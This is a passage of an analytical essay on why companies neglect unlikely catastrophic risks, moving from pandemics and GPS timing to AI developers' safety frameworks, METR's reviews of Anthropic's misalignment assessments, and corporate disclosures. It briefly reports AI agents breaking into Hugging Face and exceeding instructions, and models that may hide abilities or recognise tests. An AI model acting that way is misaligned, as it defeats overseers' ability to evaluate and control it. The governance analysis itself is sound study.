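| Diffuse responsibility | Preparation improves once one party has to answer for a failure |

### Testing them on the two cases

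The idea that companies neglect unlikely risks fits pandemics fairly well. The four companies that used the most pandemic terms all had their main market in Asia, where people remembered SARS. That memory seems to have mattered more than the odds of a pandemic, which were much the same for everyone in a connected world. Marc Weiss, a government physicist, made a similar point about satellite timing in Kiplinger's *The Scary Threat to GPS That Could Paralyze U.S. Businesses*. He thought GPS got little attention because "there have not been any major calamities yet, unlike with cybersecurity".

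An experiment could test this more directly. British planners put the annual chance of losing the satellite signals at 1 per cent at worst. Over 30 years, that becomes

1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26

or about one in four. If managers who saw the second figure bought better clocks than those who saw the first, they would be reacting to the presentation, since the two figures describe the same risk.

The normalisation of deviance explains less here than it did at NASA. Most companies had no pandemic faults of their own to get used to. SARS, swine flu and Ebola, which did little damage to most American businesses, were closer to the near misses that Dillon and Tinsley studied. The theory fits satellite timing better, because the signals have failed several times and backups have taken over. Yet Flytkjær and Sabri found that resilience had improved since 2017, whereas Vaughan's theory would predict slipping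 standards. Some of the improvement was luck, because drivers had switched to smartphones, which can also find their position from Wi-Fi and phone masts.

Structural secrecy fits satellite timing best. Flytkjær and Sabri write that many critical sectors depend on the satellites without explicitly knowing it. An equipment supplier builds a receiver into a product, an engineer installs it, and no director hears that the company now depends on a signal from space. A survey of engineers and directors at the same companies could check this, as the British survey of 1995 did for the Year 2000 problem. The explanation is weaker for pandemics, because directors could read about them in a newspaper. At most, a company's internal divisions kept directors from knowing how exposed it was, for example if only the purchasing department knew that a vital part came from one city.

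There is little evidence of strategic ignorance in either case. No executive could plausibly claim never to have heard of pandemics, so ignorance would have been a poor defence, whereas a warning in the annual report gives some protection against lawsuits. In satellite timing, the reluctant interviewees whom Flytkjær and Sabri mention hint at strategic ignorance, but they may have kept quiet about a weakness they knew well. The theory is also hard to refute, because a question that nobody asks leaves no record. A memo in which a lawyer advised against an audit would be good evidence for it, but the mere absence of an audit is weak evidence because audits cost money.

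Diffuse responsibility is the best-supported explanation. Flytkjær gives the example of airports that track aircraft by comparing when a signal reaches several antennas. If the timing failed, flights would be late, but air traffic control agencies don't pay fines for delays, so airlines and passengers would bear most of the cost. Trading firms, by contrast, have to time-stamp their transactions and lose revenue when they can't trade, and they have good backups. The comparison is imperfect because trading firms also have more money and need fewer clocks than a phone company. For pandemics, governments had visibly taken charge of public health, so every company had someone else to rely on.

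These explanations are compatible. Structural secrecy may come first, because a director who has never heard that the company depends on satellites cannot neglect the odds of losing them. The other explanations may matter only after somebody has raised the subject. Ocasio's account of attention would suggest the same order.

### Whether companies were wrong

A risk can also stay marginal for good reason. *Analyzing a More Resilient National Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Capability* (Mason, Bonomo and colleagues, 2021), a RAND study for the US Department of Homeland Security, makes this case for GPS. Mason and colleagues found the cost of an outage "surprisingly low" once they allowed for existing backups and people's ability to adapt. Drivers, for example, know the way to work, and pilots have other instruments. With these allowances, estimates of the national cost fell from billions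 of dollars a day to tens or hundreds of millions. They concluded that companies with a lot to lose buy their own backups, and that the case for a large government system was weak.

Their conclusion is less reassuring about timing than about navigation. In GPS World's *RAND*, Pat Diamond, a network executive who sits on a federal advisory board, complains that they spent their effort arguing against a duplicate GPS that nobody had asked for. They also found that a timing-only backup was cost-effective or close to it. And they largely set aside outages of months or years as implausible, although private backups would run out during outages that long.

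A rough calculation suggests that companies did underrate the risk of pandemics by their own standards. The £5 billion company in the discussion of computer security had an expected loss of £2.5 million a year from data breaches. If it also had a one-in-100 chance each year of a pandemic that would destroy 10 per cent of its value, its expected loss from pandemics would be £5 million a year, twice as much. Yet it would have had a security department and probably no one working on pandemics.

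But the value of preparing depends on how much of the loss a company can prevent. The security programme in that example prevented half the loss, or £1.25 million a year. Pandemic plans might have prevented only a tenth, or £500,000 a year, because hotels can't make people travel during a lockdown. That makes a small budget defensible. It is harder to defend companies not mentioning the risk in their annual reports, because financial materiality depends on what investors could lose, including losses that managers can't prevent.

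### When leaving a risk to the state makes sense

If a hotel can do little about a pandemic, it is reasonable for it to want a government to deal with it. One vaccine programme protects every company, and hotels could not each run their own. A national time signal is similar. CISA divided responsibility by the length of the outage. It held users responsible for short disruptions, just as hospitals keep generators for power cuts. It treated a permanent loss of GPS differently because that would require a new network and new receivers everywhere, which no single user could arrange.

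This division of labour works only if the state does its part. A US presidential directive called for a GPS backup in 2004, and Congress gave the Secretary of Transportation responsibility for a land-based timing system in 2018. In Britain, a minister answered the first London Economics estimate by pointing to a government review of the problem, according to *Caroline Nokes responds to Innovate UK report*. Six years after that review, Flytkjær found that Britain still had no widely adopted backup for satellite timing. Pandemic planning had similar gaps, and the official British inquiry concluded in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. A company that relies on the state should at least check whether the state has a plan and be able to cope until help arrives.

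The argument also applies only when the company didn't create the danger. Hotels don't create viruses, and phone companies don't cause solar storms. A factory owner who stores explosives can expect the state to run a fire brigade, but is still responsible for storing them safely.

Most AI deployers are in roughly the position of the hotel. An insurer that uses a model to sort claims can't stop a stranger from using a different model to design a pathogen, so it can sensibly leave that danger to governments. But it is responsible for its own dependence on the model. Like a company that relies on satellite timing, it should know which of its systems would stop if the supplier withdrew the model, and keep enough trained staff to work without it for some days. If a flaw disabled the same model at thousands of companies for months, only a government could organise the response.

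AI developers are closer to the owner of the explosives. They build the models, can test them before anyone else sees them, and decide when to release them. A government can't manage the danger if the company hasn't told it what the models can do. Some tasks, such as stockpiling vaccines or restraining a reckless rival, are still beyond any single developer. A developer may also reasonably ask for a law that binds its competitors if it would lose customers by taking a precaution alone, but it has no excuse for neglecting its own models while it waits. A developer that lobbies against regulation has even less basis for saying that the risk is the state's responsibility.

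Some deployers will have to meet the developer's standard. If a grid operator lets a model control its switches, a mistake could cut off power to a hospital. The operator chose to connect the model to the switches, even though it didn't build the model.

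## Recognition on paper and recognition that binds decisions

The leading AI developers accept in writing that they must test their models for dangerous abilities and keep them under control. They have published safety policies, appointed officers and invited outside reviewers. Companies have often responded to public pressure by creating new policies and offices, and sociologists have spent nearly fifty years studying how much these changed what the companies did.

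### How policy and practice come apart

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977) that organisations adopt many formal structures because lawmakers, professions and the public expect to see them. A company with the usual committees looks well run, which helps it raise money and avoid awkward questions even if the committees achieve nothing. When a structure would interfere with daily work, managers tend to keep the structure but let the work carry on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They had studied schools, which checked teachers' certificates carefully but rarely inspected their teaching.

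Decoupling can happen without anyone lying. Staff may sincerely support a policy, assume somebody else is applying it, and never carry out the inspection that would prove them wrong.

In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described a less obvious form, in which a company does everything its policy requires but has little effect on the problem. A factory may hold every fire drill on its calendar and still lose people in a fire, because the drills use a staircase that would fill with smoke. This form is harder to detect because the factory's records will look perfect. It is also more relevant to AI developers, which do run safety tests but can't be sure the tests would reveal the danger.

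*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) applies Meyer and Rowan's theory to companies that use AI. Symbolic structures include advisory committees without a veto and ethical principles that nobody enforces. Frimpong also suggests that more regulation can leave a company with less control, because each new duty gives another department a say. In an automated lending system, technology staff run the infrastructure, compliance staff interpret the rules, lawyers manage liability and a separate team oversees the data, so it may be unclear who can switch the system off. The argument is plausible, but Frimpong offers it as a hypothesis and has no data to test it.

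### Civil-rights law and the personnel office

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited employment discrimination but did not define it. In a study published in 1992, the sociologist Lauren Edelman surveyed 346 organisations to find out how they had responded. Many had created equal-opportunity offices and written new rules. An employer could show a judge that it had such an office far more easily than it could prove that none of its managers discriminated. Edelman argued that these structures demonstrated compliance while leaving managers much of their old freedom in hiring and promotion.

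The structures later influenced the law. Personnel specialists had told employers that internal grievance procedures would protect them in court, though few judges had said so. In 1998 the Supreme Court made this partly true. It allowed employers in some harassment cases to defend themselves by showing that they had taken reasonable care and that the employee had not used the available procedures. Edelman and colleagues examined about a thousand federal court opinions and found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked. Judges could come to treat AI safety policies the same way, now that some laws require developers to publish them.

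Edelman's survey recorded when each structure appeared, so it is better evidence of why employers created the offices than of what the offices did. A structure that an employer created for show might still have reduced discrimination.

### Audits and fantasy documents

Michael Power, who traced the rise of operational risk in banking, doubted that outside inspection would always remedy decoupling. *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Auditors could seldom judge medicine or teaching directly, so they checked whether the institution had a system for monitoring its own quality. Staff learned to produce the records auditors wanted, and the public felt reassured. Power called audits "rituals of verification". His main complaint was that hardly anyone had tested whether auditing worked, though he didn't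 think all of it was useless.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*, criticising "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" such as audits that examine a model without the organisation around it. In one of their historical cases, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of the 737 MAX was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. The MAX version had important differences that nobody had explained to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Boeing had real evidence, but it came from a different aircraft. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of existential risk from future AI as a distraction, so they might not welcome the comparison with catastrophic risk, but their point about evidence still applies to a model that behaves well in a test and then has to work somewhere else.

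In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody had ever handled, and called many of them "fantasy documents", which reassure the public and regulators but would not work. The oil companies that shipped crude from Alaska had a plan for a large spill in Prince William Sound, and promised to get equipment to the site within about five hours. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, the equipment took more than twelve hours to arrive, and crews recovered only a small part of the oil. Nobody had ever cleaned up a spill of that size in open water, so the planners had no experience to base their figures on.

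Almost any plan for an unprecedented disaster could count as a fantasy by this standard, even an honest one. It helps to ask whether the planners admitted what they had not tested, and whether anybody could challenge them. An electricity company drew up a plan to evacuate the area around its new nuclear plant at Shoreham, on Long Island. The plan was meant to reassure people, but it gave opponents something specific to attack. County officials concluded that evacuation was impossible and refused to take part, and the finished plant never entered commercial service.

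### Whether symbolic offices gain power

An office that a company sets up for show can still come to influence the company's decisions. Its staff learn which rules managers are breaking and find allies among regulators and colleagues. Employees and journalists can quote the company's own policy against it. Edelman allowed for this, and noted that the people who ran equal-opportunity offices often pushed for more than their employers had intended.

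Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly tested the idea in "Best Practices or Best Guesses?" (2006), which followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and black people in management. Employers made more progress when they assigned responsibility for diversity to a committee or staff member, or through a plan with goals, and training also worked better in those workplaces. The researchers compared each workplace with its own past, which controls for permanent differences between employers. But an employer might have appointed a committee just when its leaders began to care about diversity, so some of the progress attributed to the committee might have been due to the leaders.

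Privacy officers gained influence too, although Waldman met engineers who could not remember speaking to anyone from a privacy team.

AI ethics teams have a less encouraging record. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed employees they called "ethics owners" at Silicon Valley companies for "Owning Ethics" (2019). These employees had to present ethics in terms their colleagues already accepted, either as a technical problem with a technical solution or as good for business. They found it hard to raise harms that fitted neither description.

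Sanna Ali and colleagues found in "Walking the Walk of AI Ethics" (2023) that companies' practices did not match their stated principles. Product launches took priority, and managers who relied on numerical targets wanted numbers that ethics staff could not supply. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships those staff depended on. People who pressed objections anyway put their careers at some risk. The study relied on employees' accounts of their own frustrations, so it may have missed teams that were quietly effective.

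Later events mostly support what the interviewees said. Google had already forced out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell two months later, though it maintained that Gebru had resigned. Twitter cut its team in November 2022. Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020 and none after March 2023, and Meta broke up its responsible AI team in November 2023. Microsoft is a partial exception because it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and reported in 2024 that more than 400 employees worked on responsible AI, over half of them full time. That office wrote rules that product teams had to follow, whereas the ethics and society team had mostly advised designers.

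### Four tests

These cases suggest four tests of whether a company's recognition of a risk binds its decisions:

- a named person can delay a product, and still has a job afterwards;
- the budget survives a bad quarter;
- there is a recorded case in which the risk changed a decision, at some cost to the company;
- somebody outside the company can check its claims and publish an unwelcome answer.

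A company can fail one of them innocently if it has no recorded case because nothing serious has come up. That explanation becomes harder to believe over several years and many product launches.

### Budgets and the power to delay

Even in good times, OpenAI did not give its "Superalignment" team the computing power it had promised. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to the team, which would work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The following May, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests. Both of the team's leaders had just left, and OpenAI dissolved it. Jan Leike, one of the two, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said that other groups would continue the work, and it has since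 funded a good deal of safety research.

Anthropic has barely faced this test. Mowshowitz describes the third quarter of 2026 as a rough patch for the company, but its revenue grew by 45 per cent that quarter.

Several developers have given a person or group the power to delay a product. OpenAI announced in 2024 that a committee of its board could hold back a model until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This power matters only if executives bring the product to the committee first. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to approve deployments, but in late 2022 Microsoft began testing a version of Bing built on an unreleased OpenAI model with users in India before the board approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it in 2024.

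### The promise to stop

Frontier safety frameworks are documents in which developers say what they will do about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In most frameworks, the developer names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests its models as they improve. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before releasing the model or, in some cases, continuing training.

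This kind of framework could make recognition of a risk binding, because the developer decides in advance what evidence would make it stop. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to stop in the third version of the policy, in February 2026, and gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some safeguards for the most dangerous models, such as security against the best-equipped states, were more than one company could achieve alone. Governments had done little, and if Anthropic stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead. Anthropic now publishes goals for its safety work and regular reports on risk, which have largely replaced the promise to stop.

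Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, listed the change among Anthropic's failings in October. He also complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework with no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility.

Anthropic's argument about competitors has some force. If three developers are equally close to a dangerous model, a pause by the most careful one may delay the danger very little and would reduce its influence over the other two. But a developer can make the same argument whenever a pause would be expensive, which is the only time a promise to pause matters. OpenAI made a similar exception in 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every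 developer's precautions depend on its rivals', the least careful developer can set the standard for all of them.

Anthropic still has a better record than most companies on costly decisions. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed the delay of its Mythos model, strict filters on biological questions, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and support for California's AI law when regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz agrees that these cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the decision.

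The most expensive item on the list constrains the company least. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave 846.8 million shares to a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83, but giving away shares doesn't stop a launch. The Mythos delay is much better evidence that recognizing a risk can bind decisions, as is OpenAI's statement that it held back a large training run after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In both cases the developer gave up time against its competitors.

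### What METR could check

Outsiders can examine Anthropic's new reports. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, reviewed the argument in May and did not think that the report "adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026).

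Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was the second. A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), puts it at 186 pages and notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. During that time the safeguard existed on paper but did not fully work, apparently by accident. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this, but the gap shows how practice can fall short of a sincere policy.

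In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

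The reason a model is judged safe matters more than the judgment itself. A model with weak safeguards can be fairly safe if it isn't capable enough to do much harm, but only until its capabilities increase, which happens several times a year at Anthropic.

A calculation with invented figures shows what it means for a method to be unable to detect the problem. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a sound model always passes the assessment. If the assessment would catch a misaligned model half the time, the chance that a model which passed is misaligned is

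0.1 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.053

or about 5 per cent. If it would catch nine in ten, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. A developer that doesn't know which kind of assessment it has can't tell these two results apart, however many pages it writes about the model that passed.

Like Clarke's fantasy documents, the August report concerns a disaster that nobody has experienced. Unlike them, it lists weaknesses in its own argument. Anthropic acknowledges that models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that they might recognise tests more often. Anthropic also had its model Claude review the assessment, which would be worth little without human reviewers because Claude is the kind of system being assessed.

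METR's access and Anthropic's control over what METR published both changed during the autumn:

| METR's publication | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September, on the model Mythos 5.1 | Mainly information from Anthropic, plus a few tests over ten working days | Could review and edit it |
| October, on misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the August report | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
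| November, on automated research | The internal report and extensive other private data | Could redact private information, and did |

METR (2026) stated that the September evaluation was unpaid. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced in mid-October that it would give six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk-assessment team. It also said it would have no veto over the risk analysis they publish.

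METR, which had better access, accepts in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But it disagrees with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold, which it considers it plausible the models had already crossed. A threshold does little good if the developer can decide for itself, in a doubtful case, that no model has reached it. Anthropic can also change the threshold, and the policy changes it listed in August included updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

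METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check METR's reasoning for themselves. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help its rivals do the same. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the redactions.

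Anthropic therefore passes part of the outside-check test. METR published conclusions that must have been unwelcome at Anthropic, but it works there by invitation and can't delay a model.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to be the strongest formal check on the company's executives. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it acknowledged that being a public benefit corporation doesn't by itself make directors accountable to anyone except shareholders. It wanted some directors to answer to people with no financial stake in the company.

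*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the trust's design, which they worked on as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The trust holds a single special share that lets it elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Its five trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They get advance notice of certain important decisions and can ask for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though Anthropic can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

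Anthropic's trustees can't stop a launch themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a new model was reckless, they could advise the directors they had elected and, if that failed, replace them, but the model might already be on sale by then.

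The trust's majority can also depend on every seat being full. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board had seven seats in early October 2026, and the trust elected the directors for four of them. One of those four seats was vacant, so the trust's directors held three of the six occupied seats. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

It is hard to establish who can overrule the trust. Morley and colleagues wrote that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" in case the untried arrangement went wrong. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper arguing that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. But loops read the company's charter as it stood before the share sale, found no such override,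 and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public.

The share sale moved power towards the founders. Anthropic issued one special share, with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share also controls the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Employees received shares with votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

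This protects the trust from an investor who is angry about a delayed product. But the founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check. The founders also have money at stake, since each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and would keep about $4 billion after giving away the 80 per cent they have pledged. The need for employees' support is a more serious restraint. Many employees would lose money from a delay, but they also include the people who know most about what the models do, and some joined because they were worried about it.

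The founders' share disappears if fewer than three of them remain at the company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but thinks it is suited to good governance rather than to AI safety. Its first trustees included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher. Lichtenberg lists the current four as the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. These four are well equipped to judge whether executives are behaving responsibly, but they would have to rely on Anthropic's staff or on outsiders such as METR to find out whether a model is hiding what it can do.

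## How far companies recognise catastrophic AI risk now

METR could question Anthropic's staff and read its internal reports. For most other companies, outsiders have only company publications and surveys of directors. Three recent studies searched large numbers of company documents for warnings about AI, and several surveys asked directors what worried them.

### What 200 large companies acknowledge

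*Unmitigated?*, by Saeri and colleagues, examined the 100 most valuable listed companies in the world in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The researchers collected 539 documents, consisting of each company's annual report and any ethics policies, sustainability reports and other official documents that discussed AI risks. They checked which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged, using a list that MIT researchers had compiled from 74 earlier frameworks. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it didn't say what it was doing about it.

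A program searched the documents for 165 terms, such as "deepfake" and "reward hacking", and pulled out about 7,000 passages. A language model labelled each passage with any risks acknowledged there and quoted the words it had relied on. A person then reviewed the evidence for each company and risk, and made the final decision.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimated that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 54 to 70. For this estimate, they counted each of the 100 randomly drawn companies nine times, because those companies represented the other 900.

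The table compares eight of the risks with the judgement of 272 experts.

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it | Experts' estimate of the chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 39% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 50% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 36% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 44% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 54% |
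| Misalignment | 2% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | none | 53% |
| Power centralisation | none | 50% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities that could help an AI system cause mass harm, such as the ability to deceive people or spread copies of itself. "Competitive dynamics" means developers or states compromising safety as they race to build AI, and "power centralisation" means AI concentrating power among those who control it.

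The second row covers a very broad category, so it is weak evidence of widespread concern about catastrophe. PepsiCo counts because it warned that AI could help attackers write malware. The category doesn't distinguish this concern about a company's own network from an AI developer's concern about biological weapons.

Only one company in the sample of 200 acknowledged competitive dynamics. Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch publisher of professional information, warned that some other vendors "may be tempted to cut corners".

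### Comparing companies with experts

The experts' figures come from the survey that defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Assuming that organisations and governments would take no new precautions specific to AI, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030.

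Saeri and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to test whether companies acknowledge the risks that experts consider most severe. They left out the welfare of AI systems because of problems with the survey data, which left 23 risks. The method ranks the risks once by severity and once by how many companies acknowledged them, then compares the two positions of each risk:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

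Here n is the number of risks and d is the difference between a risk's two ranks. If the two lists had the same order, ρ would be 1, and if one were the reverse of the other, it would be −1. Dangerous capabilities ranked first for severity but 16th for acknowledgement, so d is 15 and d² is 225. Over all 23 risks, the squares add up to 2,352, which gives

ρ = 1 − 6 × 2,352 ÷ (23 × 528) = −0.16

The confidence interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so a strong tendency to acknowledge the most severe risks would be hard to reconcile with the data. But the interval includes zero, so the study doesn't show that companies avoid these risks. At most, it supports the conclusion that severity, as experts judge it, does little to predict what companies write about.

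Small changes in the experts' estimates would reorder their ranking, because all the estimates fall between 29 and 54 per cent. Comparing discrimination and misalignment in the table is more informative, because experts gave them almost exactly the same chance of causing severe harm. Severity therefore can't explain why 41 of the largest companies acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment.

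Absorption probably helps explain why companies acknowledge some AI risks more often than others. Before they used much AI, large companies already had lawyers or specialists to handle the risks companies now acknowledge most often, including discrimination, cyberattacks, fraud and loss of privacy, but nobody in an ordinary company had the job of handling misalignment.

Experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk on a five-point scale, and companies were about 7 percentage points more likely to acknowledge a risk for each extra point. But even in sectors that experts rated extremely vulnerable to a risk, companies failed to acknowledge it 77 per cent of the time.

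A company could fairly argue that some of these dangers don't belong in an annual report. Power centralisation is the clearest example, because if AI gives a company more power over its market, its shareholders will probably gain, and under financial materiality there may be nothing to disclose. Experts in AI risk may also overrate the importance of their own subject. Neither argument holds up well for the companies that build the models, because misalignment would be a defect in their own product.

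### Developers, and the ones missing from the sample

Thirteen of the 100 largest companies developed general-purpose AI models. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination as a risk, four acknowledged dangerous capabilities, and two acknowledged misalignment. Experts had rated such developers' responsibility to address both dangerous capabilities and misalignment at an average of 4.9 out of 5.

The two companies that acknowledged misalignment were Alphabet, which owns Google, and IBM. IBM described several ways AI agents might act against people's values, including by deception. In a brief passage quoted from a 2024 safety framework, Alphabet said that protection against systems acting against humans "may require additional Framework components".

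The 15 per cent figure is a poor guide to what the leading developers say about misalignment. The researchers chose companies by stock market value, so the group includes Samsung, Salesforce and China Mobile but not OpenAI, Anthropic or the Chinese developer DeepSeek, none of which had listed its shares at the time. Anthropic has since listed, and its prospectus discusses misaligned models. Adding it would raise the figure from two in 13 to three in 14, or 21 per cent. The researchers also excluded model cards, the documents in which developers describe the tests they ran on a particular model.

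Most of the documents also date from before the break-in at Hugging Face. The researchers finished their main search in February 2026, and a later edition might find more companies writing about AI agents that exceed their instructions.

### More warnings, few details

The other two studies follow companies over several years. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) covers 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 British companies listed in London. The share of reports that mentioned a risk from AI rose from 2.8 per cent in 2020 to 41.2 per cent in 2025. The largest jump, from 9.8 to 30.4 per cent, came in 2024, in the first full round of reports after ChatGPT appeared. Among the 339 reports collected for 2026 by April, the share was 66.4 per cent.

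They also rated how informative each warning was. A "substantive" passage had to explain how the harm would come about and include a concrete control, a named system or a measurable target. Their invented example of such a passage describes a company that has set aside £5 million to bring three AI systems into line with European law by a certain date. They rated a passage "moderate" if it only named a risk area, such as a statement that AI regulation "may affect our compliance obligations".

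In 2025, 643 reports mentioned AI risk, but only 67 of them were substantive. Those 67 made up 4.3 per cent of all reports published that year. Since 2023, the share of reports mentioning AI risk that are substantive has stayed near 10 per cent, even though many more companies now mention the subject.

The 4.3 per cent figure is slightly too low as a measure of how many reports contain at least one useful passage. Each report received the rating that most of its passages had, so a report with one detailed warning and three vague ones counted as vague.

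Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, found a similar rise in the United States when they searched more than 30,000 annual reports filed with the SEC. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risk factors rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk for 2024 but not in the description of their business.

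They then read 444 sentences from 50 companies, including the ten largest American technology companies. Most of the warnings concerned legal trouble, such as new regulation and copyright disputes, or competition, such as falling behind rivals. When the technology companies discussed harm to society, they often attributed it to other people's misuse of AI and seldom to their own part in building it.

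None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous capabilities in their annual reports, but two of them, Amazon and Alphabet, discuss these capabilities in their safety frameworks. Amazon warns that automated AI research could speed up the development of more dangerous models, and Alphabet describes a model that acquires resources and uses them to run more copies of itself. The omission of such dangers from a company's annual report therefore doesn't show that the company hasn't considered them.

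### How far to trust the labels

Each study counts something slightly different and has its own source of error. The American researchers' headline figure, 43 per cent, comes from a keyword search. They checked 385 matches by hand and found only two that were unrelated to AI, but this check covered only whether the text was about AI. They counted any mention in the risk factors section as a risk, so the figure includes some passing references.

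For the 444 sentences, two researchers worked separately and compared their labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two researchers agreed 95.5 per cent of the time on whether a sentence described a risk to the company's reputation. But few sentences did, so two people who nearly always answered "no" would agree about 82 per cent of the time by chance. Kappa was therefore (0.955 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.75. It was 0.82 for harms to society and 0.60 for competitive risks, which the researchers found harder to identify.

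Jaworski and Sutton relied on a language model and checked it against 474 passages that a person had labelled. The model found about 98 of the 101 real warnings about AI risk (a recall of 0.97) but wrongly flagged about 22 other passages (a precision of 0.82). Wrongly flagged passages would inflate the 41.2 per cent. When the researchers counted only passages that explicitly attributed the risk to AI, the figure for 2025 fell to 30 per cent, though the growth since 2020 remained.

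The true error rate may be higher. One person labelled the test set, then rechecked every passage where the model's label differed and chose the answer that seemed right, which could have favoured the model. The test passages also came from large companies' reports, so the model's accuracy on small companies' reports is unknown.

The model did much worse at sorting risks into ten categories. The researchers scored agreement by dividing the number of labels that both the person and the model used by the number that either used. If a person labels a passage "cybersecurity" and the model labels it "cybersecurity", "regulatory" and "reputational", the score is one-third. The average score was 0.33, so small differences between categories in this study mean very little.

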